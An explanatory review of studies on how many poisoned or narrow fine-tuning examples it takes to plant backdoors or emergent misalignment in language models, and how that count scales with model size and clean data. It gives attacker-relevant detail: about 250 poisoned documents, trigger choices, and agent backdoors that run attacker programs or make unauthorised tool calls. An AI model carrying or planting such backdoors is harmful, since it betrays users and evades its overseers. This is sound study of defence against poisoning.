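# How the Number of Examples Needed to Change a Language Model's Traits Depends on Model Size

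## What is counted: examples, model size and the trait

A small part of a language model's training data can change its behaviour a great deal. A few hundred documents can teach a model a hidden response to a secret phrase. A few thousand examples of bad code can lead a model to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, and further training on good examples can often reverse this. It is not obvious how these numbers change as developers build larger models. If a larger model needs proportionally more bad examples before it goes wrong, its size gives some protection against contaminated data. If it needs the same number or fewer, contamination becomes easier as models grow, because larger models also train on more unchecked text.

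Measuring how the number of examples needed depends on model size requires counting the examples needed at each size, and fewer studies do this than it may seem. Many instead give models of several sizes the same amount of data and compare how strongly each responds. Those results can't always be converted into a count.

### Parameters, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that determine the prediction, and training adjusts them. Model size here means the number of parameters, with "8B" short for eight billion. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any given piece of text, so their size can mean either the total or the number in use. Companies often publish neither figure for their closed models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber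 and Goldstein, 2026) compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with 12 open models of up to 671B. It uses total parameters throughout, with an outside estimate of 200B for GPT-4o.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns from scratch to predict a large body of text, much of it from the public web. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so a 13B model would train on about 260 billion tokens and a 6.5B model on about 130 billion.

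Fine-tuning is additional training on a much smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and their customers use it to adapt the assistant to a task. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular form that takes relatively little compute. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. A higher rank lets the adapter make more complex changes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned the same 14B model with either a single rank-1 adapter, which is close to the smallest change LoRA allows, or rank-32 adapters spread through the network.

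In both stages, the training algorithm processes the data in batches. After each batch, it calculates which direction to change each weight, and the learning rate controls the size of the change. Each update is a step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. The training recipe consists of the batch size, the learning rate, the number of steps or epochs, and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

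### Two kinds of planted trait

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary testing can miss it. To study backdoors, researchers mix clean data with poisoned examples, which are documents or conversations that teach the unwanted behaviour. The poison fraction is the share of all examples, or of all tokens, that is poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted three backdoors: producing gibberish, switching from English to German, and complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. For the last two they reported the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. For gibberish they measured the rise in perplexity, roughly how improbable the output text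 is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

Emergent misalignment is misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts, without any trigger, after fine-tuning on examples from a single domain, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful definition, which requires that the prompt and the bad content both lie outside the training domain and that the change be in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model that trains on bad medical advice and then gives more of it does not qualify, and neither does one that has merely become incoherent. Re-alignment is further fine-tuning on good examples until the model behaves well again.

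### The threshold count and the dose-response curve

Researchers train copies of a model on different numbers of examples, measure how often the trait appears in each copy, and plot that rate against the number of examples. The plot is called a dose-response curve, a term borrowed from pharmacology. The threshold count is the smallest number of examples N at which the measured rate r(N) exceeds a chosen level s. Researchers try only a few values of N, so they usually learn a range for the threshold count instead of its exact value. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed in pretraining while 250 worked at every model size tested, so each model's threshold lies somewhere between the two and could still differ with size within that range.

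A threshold count also means little until the trait, the level and the recipe are all on the table.

The number of examples needed depends on which trait is measured, because the same run can change one trait early and another late. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned a base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B, before any training as an assistant) on insecure code in batches of 128. In one run, the model's score on their broad alignment test held up until step 36 of 40, after about 4,600 examples. Its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common falsehoods, was already falling after step 3, or fewer than 400 examples.

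The measured rate of a trait depends on the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original work on emergent misalignment found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A second language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100. By common convention, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different judge or cut-off substantially changed the rate for identical outputs. Cut-offs can also change the curve's shape. Rao and colleagues revisit a 2023 argument about model abilities, that a coarse pass-or-fail measure can make a smooth change look like a sudden jump. If answers drift steadily from an alignment score of 60 towards 20, the misalignment rate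 stays near zero and then climbs quickly as they fall below 30, so the apparent threshold depends partly on the choice of cut-off.

As for the level, Souly and colleagues fitted equations to their fine-tuning results. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, they got

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^N)

where N is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the whole dataset. With n at 10,000, the equation gives a threshold count of 19 for a 50% success rate and 33 for 80%. For 90% it gives none at all, since the curve never rises above 86%. That ceiling is probably an artefact of the fit. One of their own Llama models, after 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests. They warn that many functions fit the range they studied about equally well, and that small changes to the data can produce a different equation.

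Training settings can change the number of examples needed severalfold, even when the model, data and trait stay the same. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 1,000 examples, they needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% attack success at the highest learning rate they tried, and 90 at the lowest, which was a sixteenth of the highest. They also found that putting more poisoned examples in each batch raised the number needed. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of consecutive training steps on poisoned data, which a count of examples measures only indirectly.

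The same number of examples can provide different amounts of training, because examples vary in length. Rao and colleagues at first saw a misaligned model recover after about 40 good examples and then resist being misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

### Three ways to vary size and data

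As models grow, the threshold count could change with the number of parameters, P, and the amount of clean data, C. A simplified model makes the count proportional to P^a × C^b. The exponent b is zero if only the absolute number of poisoned examples matters, and one if only the poisoned fraction matters, because ten times as much clean data then requires ten times as many poisoned examples. If a is negative, larger models need fewer examples for the same amount of clean data. Experiments in this field use three designs, each of which constrains a different part of this expression.

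One is to keep the model and the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data. Souly and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also pretrained 600M and 2B models on half and on double the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. An experiment like this isolates b, and it is the cleanest way to find out whether the effect depends on the fraction of poisoned examples or their number. It gives no information about a, because P never changes.

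Growing the model and its clean data together is closer to what developers do. The main pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues went from 600M to 13B parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, with the number of poisoned documents held constant. Runs like these measure only the sum of a and b. If the threshold count stays flat, both may be zero, or, as Souly and colleagues suggest may be the case, larger models may learn from fewer examples while the extra clean text dilutes the poison by about the same amount. Both explanations predict the same threshold for the next model trained at the same ratio of data to parameters, but different thresholds for a large model trained on unusually little data or a small one trained on a lot. Their runs on half and double the data help to separate the two explanations, though only at the two smallest sizes.

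The remaining design gives models of different sizes identical data, so that C is constant and any difference comes from a or from something else that differs between the models. The data can be mixed or wholly narrow. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used mixed data in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5B to 72B parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% were poisoned. Because every set was the same size, these percentages always correspond to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 examples, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fraction from that of the count. It can show whether larger models respond more strongly to the same poisoned data, which was the question Bowen and colleagues were asking. Later work, including the pretraining runs just described, examined whether the fraction or the count matters.

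When the training data is wholly narrow, the poison fraction is 100% for every model and the only dose is the size of the dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein gave each of their open models the same 5,400 code examples but chose a learning rate separately for each, so the training recipe changed along with model size. They saved several checkpoints (copies of the model part-way through training), which give something like a dose-response curve within a single run. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment up to step 8, or about 1,000 examples. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B showed none until step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another, so chance alone can change the count by a factor of two. These are the closest the design comes to threshold counts, but the criterion is statistical significance rather than a stated rate, and a checkpoint from the middle of a long run need not match the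 end of a shorter one. Comparing them with a count from Bowen and colleagues would be harder still, because the 24 models in that study went through their data five times in batches of four, for 6,250 steps compared with 43 in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs.

### Why one dose does not give a count

Most comparisons of model sizes test only one number of training examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, up from 0% before. Suppose a smaller model gave misaligned answers 5% of the time (an invented figure) after the same 6,000 examples. These two results would not show how many examples the smaller model needs to reach 20%.

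The number of examples the small model needs to match the large one depends on the curve relating the trait's rate, r, to the number of examples, N. A simple choice is r(N) = N/(N + K), where K is the number of examples at which the rate reaches one half. For the large model, 6,000/(6,000 + K) = 0.20 gives K = 24,000. For the small one, 6,000/(6,000 + K) = 0.05 gives K = 114,000. Setting N/(N + 114,000) to 0.20 gives N = 28,500, which is 4.75 times the original 6,000. Under this formula the ratio is 4.75 at every rate, so the large model always needs about a fifth as many examples as the small one.

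If the curve is steeper, with N and K each raised to the fourth power, the rate stays low for a while and then rises fast. This curve fits the same two measurements perfectly, but the small model now needs only about 8,900 examples, roughly one and a half times as many as the large model. The small model's curve could also level off at 5%, perhaps because most of its answers are too muddled to score as misaligned. It would then never reach 20%, however many examples were used, so it would have no threshold count at that level.

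All three curves pass through the same points at 6,000 examples. Training the small model again at a higher dose, or preferably at several, would distinguish them. The gap between 20% and 5% is also about as large as the gap from changing the question set for a single model, which is a reason for caution in inferring any curve from it.

Scores near the maximum or zero are even less informative. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both came close to the maximum score when Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned them on politically slanted articles, so the scores don't show which model is easier to change. Smaller doses might have shown a difference. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment nearly absent in weaker models. If a model shows no misalignment after 6,000 examples, we learn only that its threshold count, if it has one, is higher than that.

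## Pretraining backdoors: about 250 documents at every size tested

Before late 2025, researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 604M to 7B parameters, with 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned. They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models. Three appeared after a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the user's prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth was a bias towards one product or one false fact that needed no trigger. After ordinary assistant training, every behaviour except the compliance backdoor persisted to a measurable degree.

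For gibberish only, they also lowered the poison rate in tenfold steps to find the smallest rate that would work. The behaviour was clear at 0.001% of tokens, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%.

All five models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an attack needs a certain percentage of poisoned data or a certain amount. The distinction matters for large models because a larger training set gives protection only if the requirement is a percentage. If it were 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a 13B model trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and a billion for a model trained on a trillion tokens. Few people could place that much text on the web unnoticed.

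### Seventy-two models

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the experiment that separates the two possibilities. They pretrained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters, each on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through it. They also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double that amount of text, with the same three numbers of poisoned documents. This gave 24 configurations, each trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

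The planted backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, a behaviour the team borrowed from Zhang and colleagues. Researchers can measure gibberish on a half-trained model, whereas a backdoor for harmful requests only becomes visible after the model has learned to refuse them, because a raw text predictor completes harmful text anyway. To score a model, the team had it continue each of 300 excerpts of ordinary text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two continuations.

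The models trained with 250 poisoned documents ended with a perplexity increase of more than 200, over four times the team's threshold for success. Those trained with 100 did not reliably learn the backdoor.

With 500 documents, the four Chinchilla-optimal models behave similarly. All of them start producing gibberish between roughly 25% and 55% of the way through training, and they finish with perplexity increases of about 355 to 460. With 250 documents, the sizes differ more. In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, the 2B model starts producing gibberish first, about 45% of the way through, followed by the 7B and 13B models at 55 to 60%. The 600M model is last, at about 75%, and finishes with an increase of about 240, while the others reach 400 or more. By the study's threshold of 50, 250 documents are enough at every size. With a threshold of 300, they would not have been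 enough for the smallest model, so the finding that the same number works at every size depends partly on the low threshold.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the clean data in each combination. Its last column gives the approximate number of poisoned documents a model had seen when the gibberish began, according to Anthropic's charts.

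| Model | Clean tokens | 100 documents as a share | 250 documents as a share | Documents seen at onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half data | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% | 150–250 |
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 150–250 |
| 600M, double data | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.0018% | 150–250 |
| 2B, half data | 20 billion | 0.00084% | 0.0021% | 100–200 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% | 100–200 |
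| 2B, double data | 80 billion | 0.00021% | 0.00053% | 100–200 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% | 100–125 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.000065% | 0.00016% | 100–125 |

The poison fraction did not decide the outcome, because some runs with lower fractions learned the backdoor while a run with a higher fraction failed. The 600M model trained on half data, with 100 documents in 6 billion tokens, had a poison fraction of 0.0028% and failed to learn the backdoor. The 13B model learned it from 250 documents, at about a seventeenth of that fraction. The same reversal happens within one model size. The 600M model learned the backdoor from 250 documents in 24 billion tokens, which is also a lower fraction than in the failed run.

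The older result fits these numbers reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect at one million poisoned tokens but not at 100,000, the next lowest amount they tested. The range from Souly and colleagues, 168,000 to 420,000 tokens, falls between the two. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used much shorter documents and measured the behaviour after assistant training. Souly and colleagues did not vary document length, so we can't tell from their runs whether the effect depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens.

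### Do two effects cancel?

The number of poisoned documents needed could stay flat from 600M to 13B parameters because larger models learn faster from each document, which offsets the dilution from the extra clean text they are trained on.

If the 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly, the 600M model is trained on one every 48 million tokens, and the 13B model on one every billion. The text in between would tend to push the weights towards ordinary prediction, so dilution would give the larger model over twenty times as much training in which to lose what the last poisoned document taught it. If the larger model also learns more from each document, the backdoor may end up about as strong in both.

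The four main runs measure only the sum of the exponents in the previous section's formula, P^a × C^b, where a is the exponent for model size and b is the exponent for clean data. The final results place each threshold between 100 and 250 documents, a factor of 2.5. Across a 22-fold range of model sizes, this shows only that a + b is within about 0.3 of zero.

The runs with half and double the data test b by itself, over a fourfold range of clean data. At both ends of that range, 100 documents failed and 250 worked. Treating those outcomes as exact, four times as much clean data raised the threshold by a factor of less than 2.5, so b is below about 0.66. This rules out b = 1, where only the fraction matters, but not b = 0.5 with a = −0.5. In that case, going from 600M to 13B would multiply the requirement by 4.7 through dilution and divide it by 4.7 through faster learning, so the final results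 would be as flat as those observed.

The training curves make a strong dilution effect unlikely, but there could still be a weak one. If b were 0.5, a model trained on double data would need twice as many poisoned documents before gibberish sets in as the same model trained on half data. Instead, the onset comes after roughly 150 to 250 documents in all three cases at 600M, and after roughly 100 to 200 at 2B. An exponent of 0.2 would shift the onset by only about a third over this fourfold range of data, which is too small a change to rule out with these curves.

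The larger models were not trained on half or double the text, but their 250- and 500-document runs provide another check on the effect of clean data. By the time a model in a 250-document run has seen a given number of poisoned documents, it has read twice as much clean text as the same model in a 500-document run. At 7B and 13B, gibberish begins after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both runs, so doubling the clean text between poisoned documents made little difference at these sizes either. The comparison is imperfect because the model in the 250-document run is also further along in training at that point, and a better-trained model may learn the backdoor more readily.

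The 600M model on double data (24 billion tokens) and the 2B model on half data (20 billion) were trained on nearly the same amount of clean data, and the 2B model needed somewhat fewer poisoned documents before it began producing gibberish. Across the four main runs, the number needed falls from 150–250 at 600M to 100–125 at 13B, which gives an a + b of around −0.1 to −0.2. That looks like larger models learning slightly faster while clean data barely raises the number of poisoned documents needed. But these ranges are read from charts with three seeds per line, and in the 500-document runs the lines for the four sizes overlap heavily.

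Zhang and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of model size, because all their models read identical data. They found no clear relation between size and the strength of the gibberish backdoor, but they tested doses ten times apart, too coarse to detect a twofold or threefold difference in the dose needed. Larger models did leak more with the backdoor that repeats the user's prompt.

So the half and double runs rule out large effects that cancel each other, at least at 600M and 2B, but not small ones. Small exponents could still matter over a wide enough range. With b = 0.2 and nothing to offset it, a hundred times as much clean data would multiply the threshold count by 2.5.

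### Pythia: poison per batch and slow forgetting

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied more detailed questions with Pythia-6.9B, an open model. Its developers had released its code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states, which let the team resume the original training from a checkpoint and change the rest of the run. They trained the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. This is more demanding than producing gibberish, because the model has to change language while keeping its output coherent.

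One set of runs started from the midpoint of Pythia's training and continued for 300 steps, with poison making up 0.1% to 5% of the data. When attack success was plotted against the number of poisoned examples seen so far, the runs followed the same curve. A run with a low poison rate took longer to reach the same level of attack success and trained on more clean text along the way. The equation fitted to the Pythia results has no term for the amount of clean data.

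Denser poisoned batches raised the number of poisoned examples needed, but the spacing between those batches had little effect. The experiments filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch with poisoned examples and placed such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

Denser poisoning would require more poisoned examples in total if, as Souly and colleagues suspect, a model needs a certain number of consecutive updates on poisoned data. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so a half-poisoned batch contains 512 poisoned examples, while one at 10% contains about 102. Suppose a backdoor took exactly twenty updates. It would then need about 2,000 poisoned examples at the lower density and 10,000 at the higher. The real relation is presumably less strict, since a denser batch also trains the backdoor more strongly. Souly and colleagues expect the effect to be unimportant in a realistic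 attack, where poisoned documents would rarely share a batch. The same is probably true of their main runs, in which 250 documents among billions of tokens would have been spread over nearly 250 updates. The number of documents needed may therefore reflect the number of updates needed.

Another Pythia experiment tested whether a model that has already read a great deal of clean text is harder to corrupt. The team took checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the original 143,000 batches and trained each on ten batches of pure poison, all at the same learning rate. All three models had a high attack success rate after four batches. At 2,048 tokens per example, the checkpoints had read from about 73 billion to about 298 billion tokens, so the experiment covers another fourfold range of clean data, at a model size well above 2B. It addresses only part of the dilution question, because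 all the clean text came before the poison and none came between poisoned batches.

Further training on clean text weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained several poisoned Pythia models on ordinary text for at least 1,700 more steps, and attack success fell slowly. Every model started near 100%, but the rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They had only three such cases and drew no rule from them. One model's attack success fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. In the model they poisoned with five batches near the end of pretraining, attack success declined approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

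This decay is the only Pythia result in which clean data clearly counteracts the poison, and it limits the finding that the required number of documents stays about the same across model sizes. In the main runs, poisoned documents appeared until the end of training. If all 250 had appeared in the first tenth of the data, the model could have forgotten them during the rest of training, and a larger model would have had more tokens in which to do so. The number needed when poison is concentrated in one part of training would have to be measured separately.

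Clean training also made the backdoor harder to detect. Just after poisoning, the models sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training mostly stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. On seven standard benchmarks, the poisoned model and the original differed by no more than one percentage point. Fine-tuning on examples that reversed the behaviour removed the backdoor far more effectively than training on ordinary text, bringing its success rate close to zero.

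### Behaviours harder than gibberish

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, and the team measured it before any assistant training. Souly and colleagues and Anthropic both say it is unclear whether the same number of documents would work for more complex behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but argues that a gibberish backdoor in a model much smaller than today's largest does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

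*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to a test. Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to make a command-line agent run an attacker's program when it meets a trigger. They pretrained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on the same 100 billion tokens and added poison only at that stage. They then trained the models into working agents on clean data, using example conversations, preference pairs and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt ran the program, which is a generous measure.

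The poison made up 0.1% of tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. One trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in a normal request, and it set off the backdoor on 92.7% of prompts at 4B, 51.9% at 1.7B and 13.1% at 0.6B. The other was a rare string of characters hidden in text the agent reads, with rates of 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%. The larger models therefore had stronger backdoors after training on the same amount of data. Because all three models got the same dose, these results mostly show how strong the backdoor was rather than how many documents it needed. But the file-path results do bound the number needed for a 50% success rate. That number is at most 500,000 documents at 4B and, by a small margin, at 1.7B. At 0.6B it is more than 500,000, if that model can reach 50% at all. This is one of the few cases in which larger models demonstrably need fewer documents for the same amount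 of clean data.

These figures are far from 250. Hu and colleagues also tested lower doses at 4B, using the rare string as the trigger and one seed per dose. The backdoor fired on 20% of prompts when poisoned documents made up 0.1% of tokens, on 0.8% at a tenth of that dose (about 50,000 documents), and on 1.4% at 2,500 documents. They attribute the higher rate at the lowest dose to noise. The backdoor never fired without the trigger, so some of it survived, but 1.4% is a weak effect for ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed.

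The 2,500 documents for the agent backdoor came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents of the gibberish runs. On these similar token budgets, the gibberish backdoor took hold firmly and the agent backdoor hardly at all. The agent behaviour was harder, but it also had to survive three stages of clean training, unlike the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' runs. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of the two explains the difference. The content of the documents also mattered a great deal, so a document count for an agent backdoor means little unless the kind of document is specified. With the file-path trigger at 4B, two ways of writing the poisoned documents gave success rates of 92.7% and 3.2% at the same poisoning rate.

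Results differ on how much of a poisoning effect larger models keep through later training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models from 65M to 1.3B parameters on 40 tokens per parameter and tried to make them favour one company over a rival, with no trigger. They held the poison fraction constant across sizes, at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens. Before fine-tuning, the bias was about equally strong at every size, especially at the higher rates. After the same clean fine-tuning, the 65M model kept about 40% of the effect and the 709M model kept less than 15%, the opposite of what the agent results would suggest.

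The results before fine-tuning are hard to reconcile with a constant count. The 1.3B model saw twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the 65M model, because its training set was twenty times larger. If only the absolute amount mattered, the larger model should have been more biased, unless the bias had already reached its ceiling in the small model. A ceiling is plausible at the higher poisoning rates, where bias matched most closely across sizes. Without tests of lower doses at each size, it remains unclear whether a ceiling hid the effect of the extra tokens or the absolute amount isn't all that matters.

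Graf and colleagues also simulated web comments and ran the pages through standard crawling and filtering steps. They estimated that about 0.13% of an attacker's attempts to plant poison would reach the training data. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies remained.

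The clean text may explain the difference between gibberish and company bias. A rare trigger never appears in it, so ordinary documents give the model no evidence against the backdoor. With company bias, the poison has to outweigh any clean text about the two companies. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly. Clean examples can also help a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that small sets of poisoned fine-tuning examples that failed by themselves worked once mixed with clean examples of the same task and format.

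If the poison fraction matters because poison competes with clean text, it should matter most for a model's general quality, where both affect the same predictions. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse poisoned models predict clean text, using no trigger and higher poison rates than in backdoor work. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, k × ε^m, where ε is the poison fraction, and both k and m grew with model size. Standard theory predicts m = 2, because a small fraction of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of that distance. In the trained models m was not a whole number, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. However, they compared models at a fixed number of training tokens, so the fraction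 and the count of poisoned tokens rose together, and the law would look the same whichever one caused the damage.

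## Backdoors planted in fine-tuning: how little the amount of clean data matters

Fine-tuning takes far less computing than pretraining, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more widely. Souly and colleagues varied it fourfold for a given model in pretraining and a hundredfold in fine-tuning, from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning barely changed.

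These experiments vary the amount of clean data, not the size of the model. If the number of poisoned examples needed stays the same as the clean data grows, a bigger dataset does not protect a given model, but a bigger model may still need a different number.

### Harmful requests and German answers

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to keep refusing harmful requests unless they came with a trigger phrase. Each dataset mixed ordinary questions and answers, harmful questions followed by refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful question with the trigger got a harmful answer. Each dataset had as many refusals as poisoned examples, and ordinary examples made up the rest. The team trained the model on the shuffled data once, in batches of 32. GPT-4o then judged whether the model complied with harmful questions that were not in the training set. The team ran each combination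 five times.

With 20 poisoned examples among 1,000, roughly every other batch contains one, while with 20 among 100,000, the model trains on about 156 batches between one poisoned example and the next. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the models still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

The team ran the same test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and got a similar result. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer English questions in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09% of the largest. If success depended on the poisoned fraction, an attack that needed 50 examples in the smallest dataset would have needed 5,000 in the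 largest.

The three thresholds all lie between 50 and 90, so they differ by at most a factor of 1.8 while the amount of clean data varies a hundredfold. This puts b, the exponent for clean data, between about −0.13 and 0.13, a much tighter limit than the 0.66 from the pretraining runs. The team ran each setting only one to three times, so they could have missed a small drift between 50 and 90.

GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than the 8B Llama model before it reliably complied with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues could not determine why. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, and the difference could come from LoRA, the learning rate and its schedule, or model size. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that larger models are harder to poison.

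### What the fitted equations imply

To summarise the Llama results, Souly and colleagues had a program search through many possible formulas for a simple one that fitted the data. It found the equation given earlier, for N poisoned examples among n in total:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^N)

With no poison, the exponent is −1 and the predicted success rate is 0.86/n, which is close to zero. Each added poisoned example moves the exponent 14% closer to zero, so n has less and less influence.

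| Poisoned examples | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |

Solving the equation for N gives the threshold count for a chosen success rate s:

N = ln(ln n / ln(0.86/s)) / 0.151

For a success rate of 60%, ln(0.86/0.6) is 0.36. With n = 1,000 examples, ln n is 6.91, and dividing by 0.36 gives 19.2. Dividing ln(19.2), which is 2.95, by 0.151 gives about 20 poisoned examples. With 100,000 examples, ln n is 11.51 and the same steps give about 23. The count grows very slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of n, so squaring the size of the dataset adds fewer than five poisoned examples.

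With 10 poisoned examples, the predicted success rate is almost three times as high in the smallest dataset as in the largest, so clean data clearly weakens the backdoor when there are that few. But the number of poisoned examples needed to reach 60% success differs between the two datasets by only three or four, so an attacker could compensate for the extra clean data by adding a few more.

The equation deserves limited trust. It is sensitive to small changes in the data and depends on which mathematical operations the search program may use, as Souly and colleagues warn. Their selection rules also called for a formula that included dataset size, n, although the one they reported for Pythia does not, so the presence of n in the Llama equation is weak evidence that dataset size has any effect. Extrapolating is riskier still. The formula gives a threshold of 29 for a trillion examples, but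 nobody has tested a dataset near that size.

The equation for the German-answer runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/n)^(0.9^N), predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the measured 50 to 90. Rounding could account for the gap. If the 0.9 were really 0.94, the equation would give 54 to 63. Changing 0.9 to 0.94 raises the predicted count more than multiplying the clean data by 100 does.

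### Other behaviours need other counts

Several later studies also found that the count matters more than the fraction, but they arrived at very different counts.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, came closest to the original setting. Their poisoned examples paired harmful questions and a trigger word with the answer "Sure". They found a sharp threshold at around 50 poisoned examples, which stayed largely the same across fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

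An agent backdoor needed at least ten times as many poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B to make an extra, unauthorised tool call whenever the date in its instructions fell in a chosen year. Over 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even where nearly half the data was poisoned, and installation became common only from about 1,000. They found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by the fraction of data that was poisoned.

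Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same data but different random seeds ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The threshold is better understood as the number of examples at which a backdoor becomes likely to be installed.

Pallakonda and colleagues did not test why their count was so much higher. Each of their poisoned conversations had a clean version that differed only in the year and the extra call, so the model had to learn a fine distinction. It also had to reproduce one exact command, and a rate of 90% is a stricter standard than 60% or 80%. The kind of trigger can matter just as much. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), with 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, a trigger that made sense in its context worked on 98.2% of prompts, while a random string of 100 tokens worked on 8.4%. Raising the poisoned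 share to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59%.

The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied the version in which a program checks each answer, for example to a maths problem. About 200 poisoned prompts planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, and the backdoor's success rate stayed much the same when the amount of clean data changed. When five models were trained on the poisoned prompts alone, for three kinds of task, the success rate in all 15 cases was within four percentage points of the rate with thousands of clean problems mixed in.

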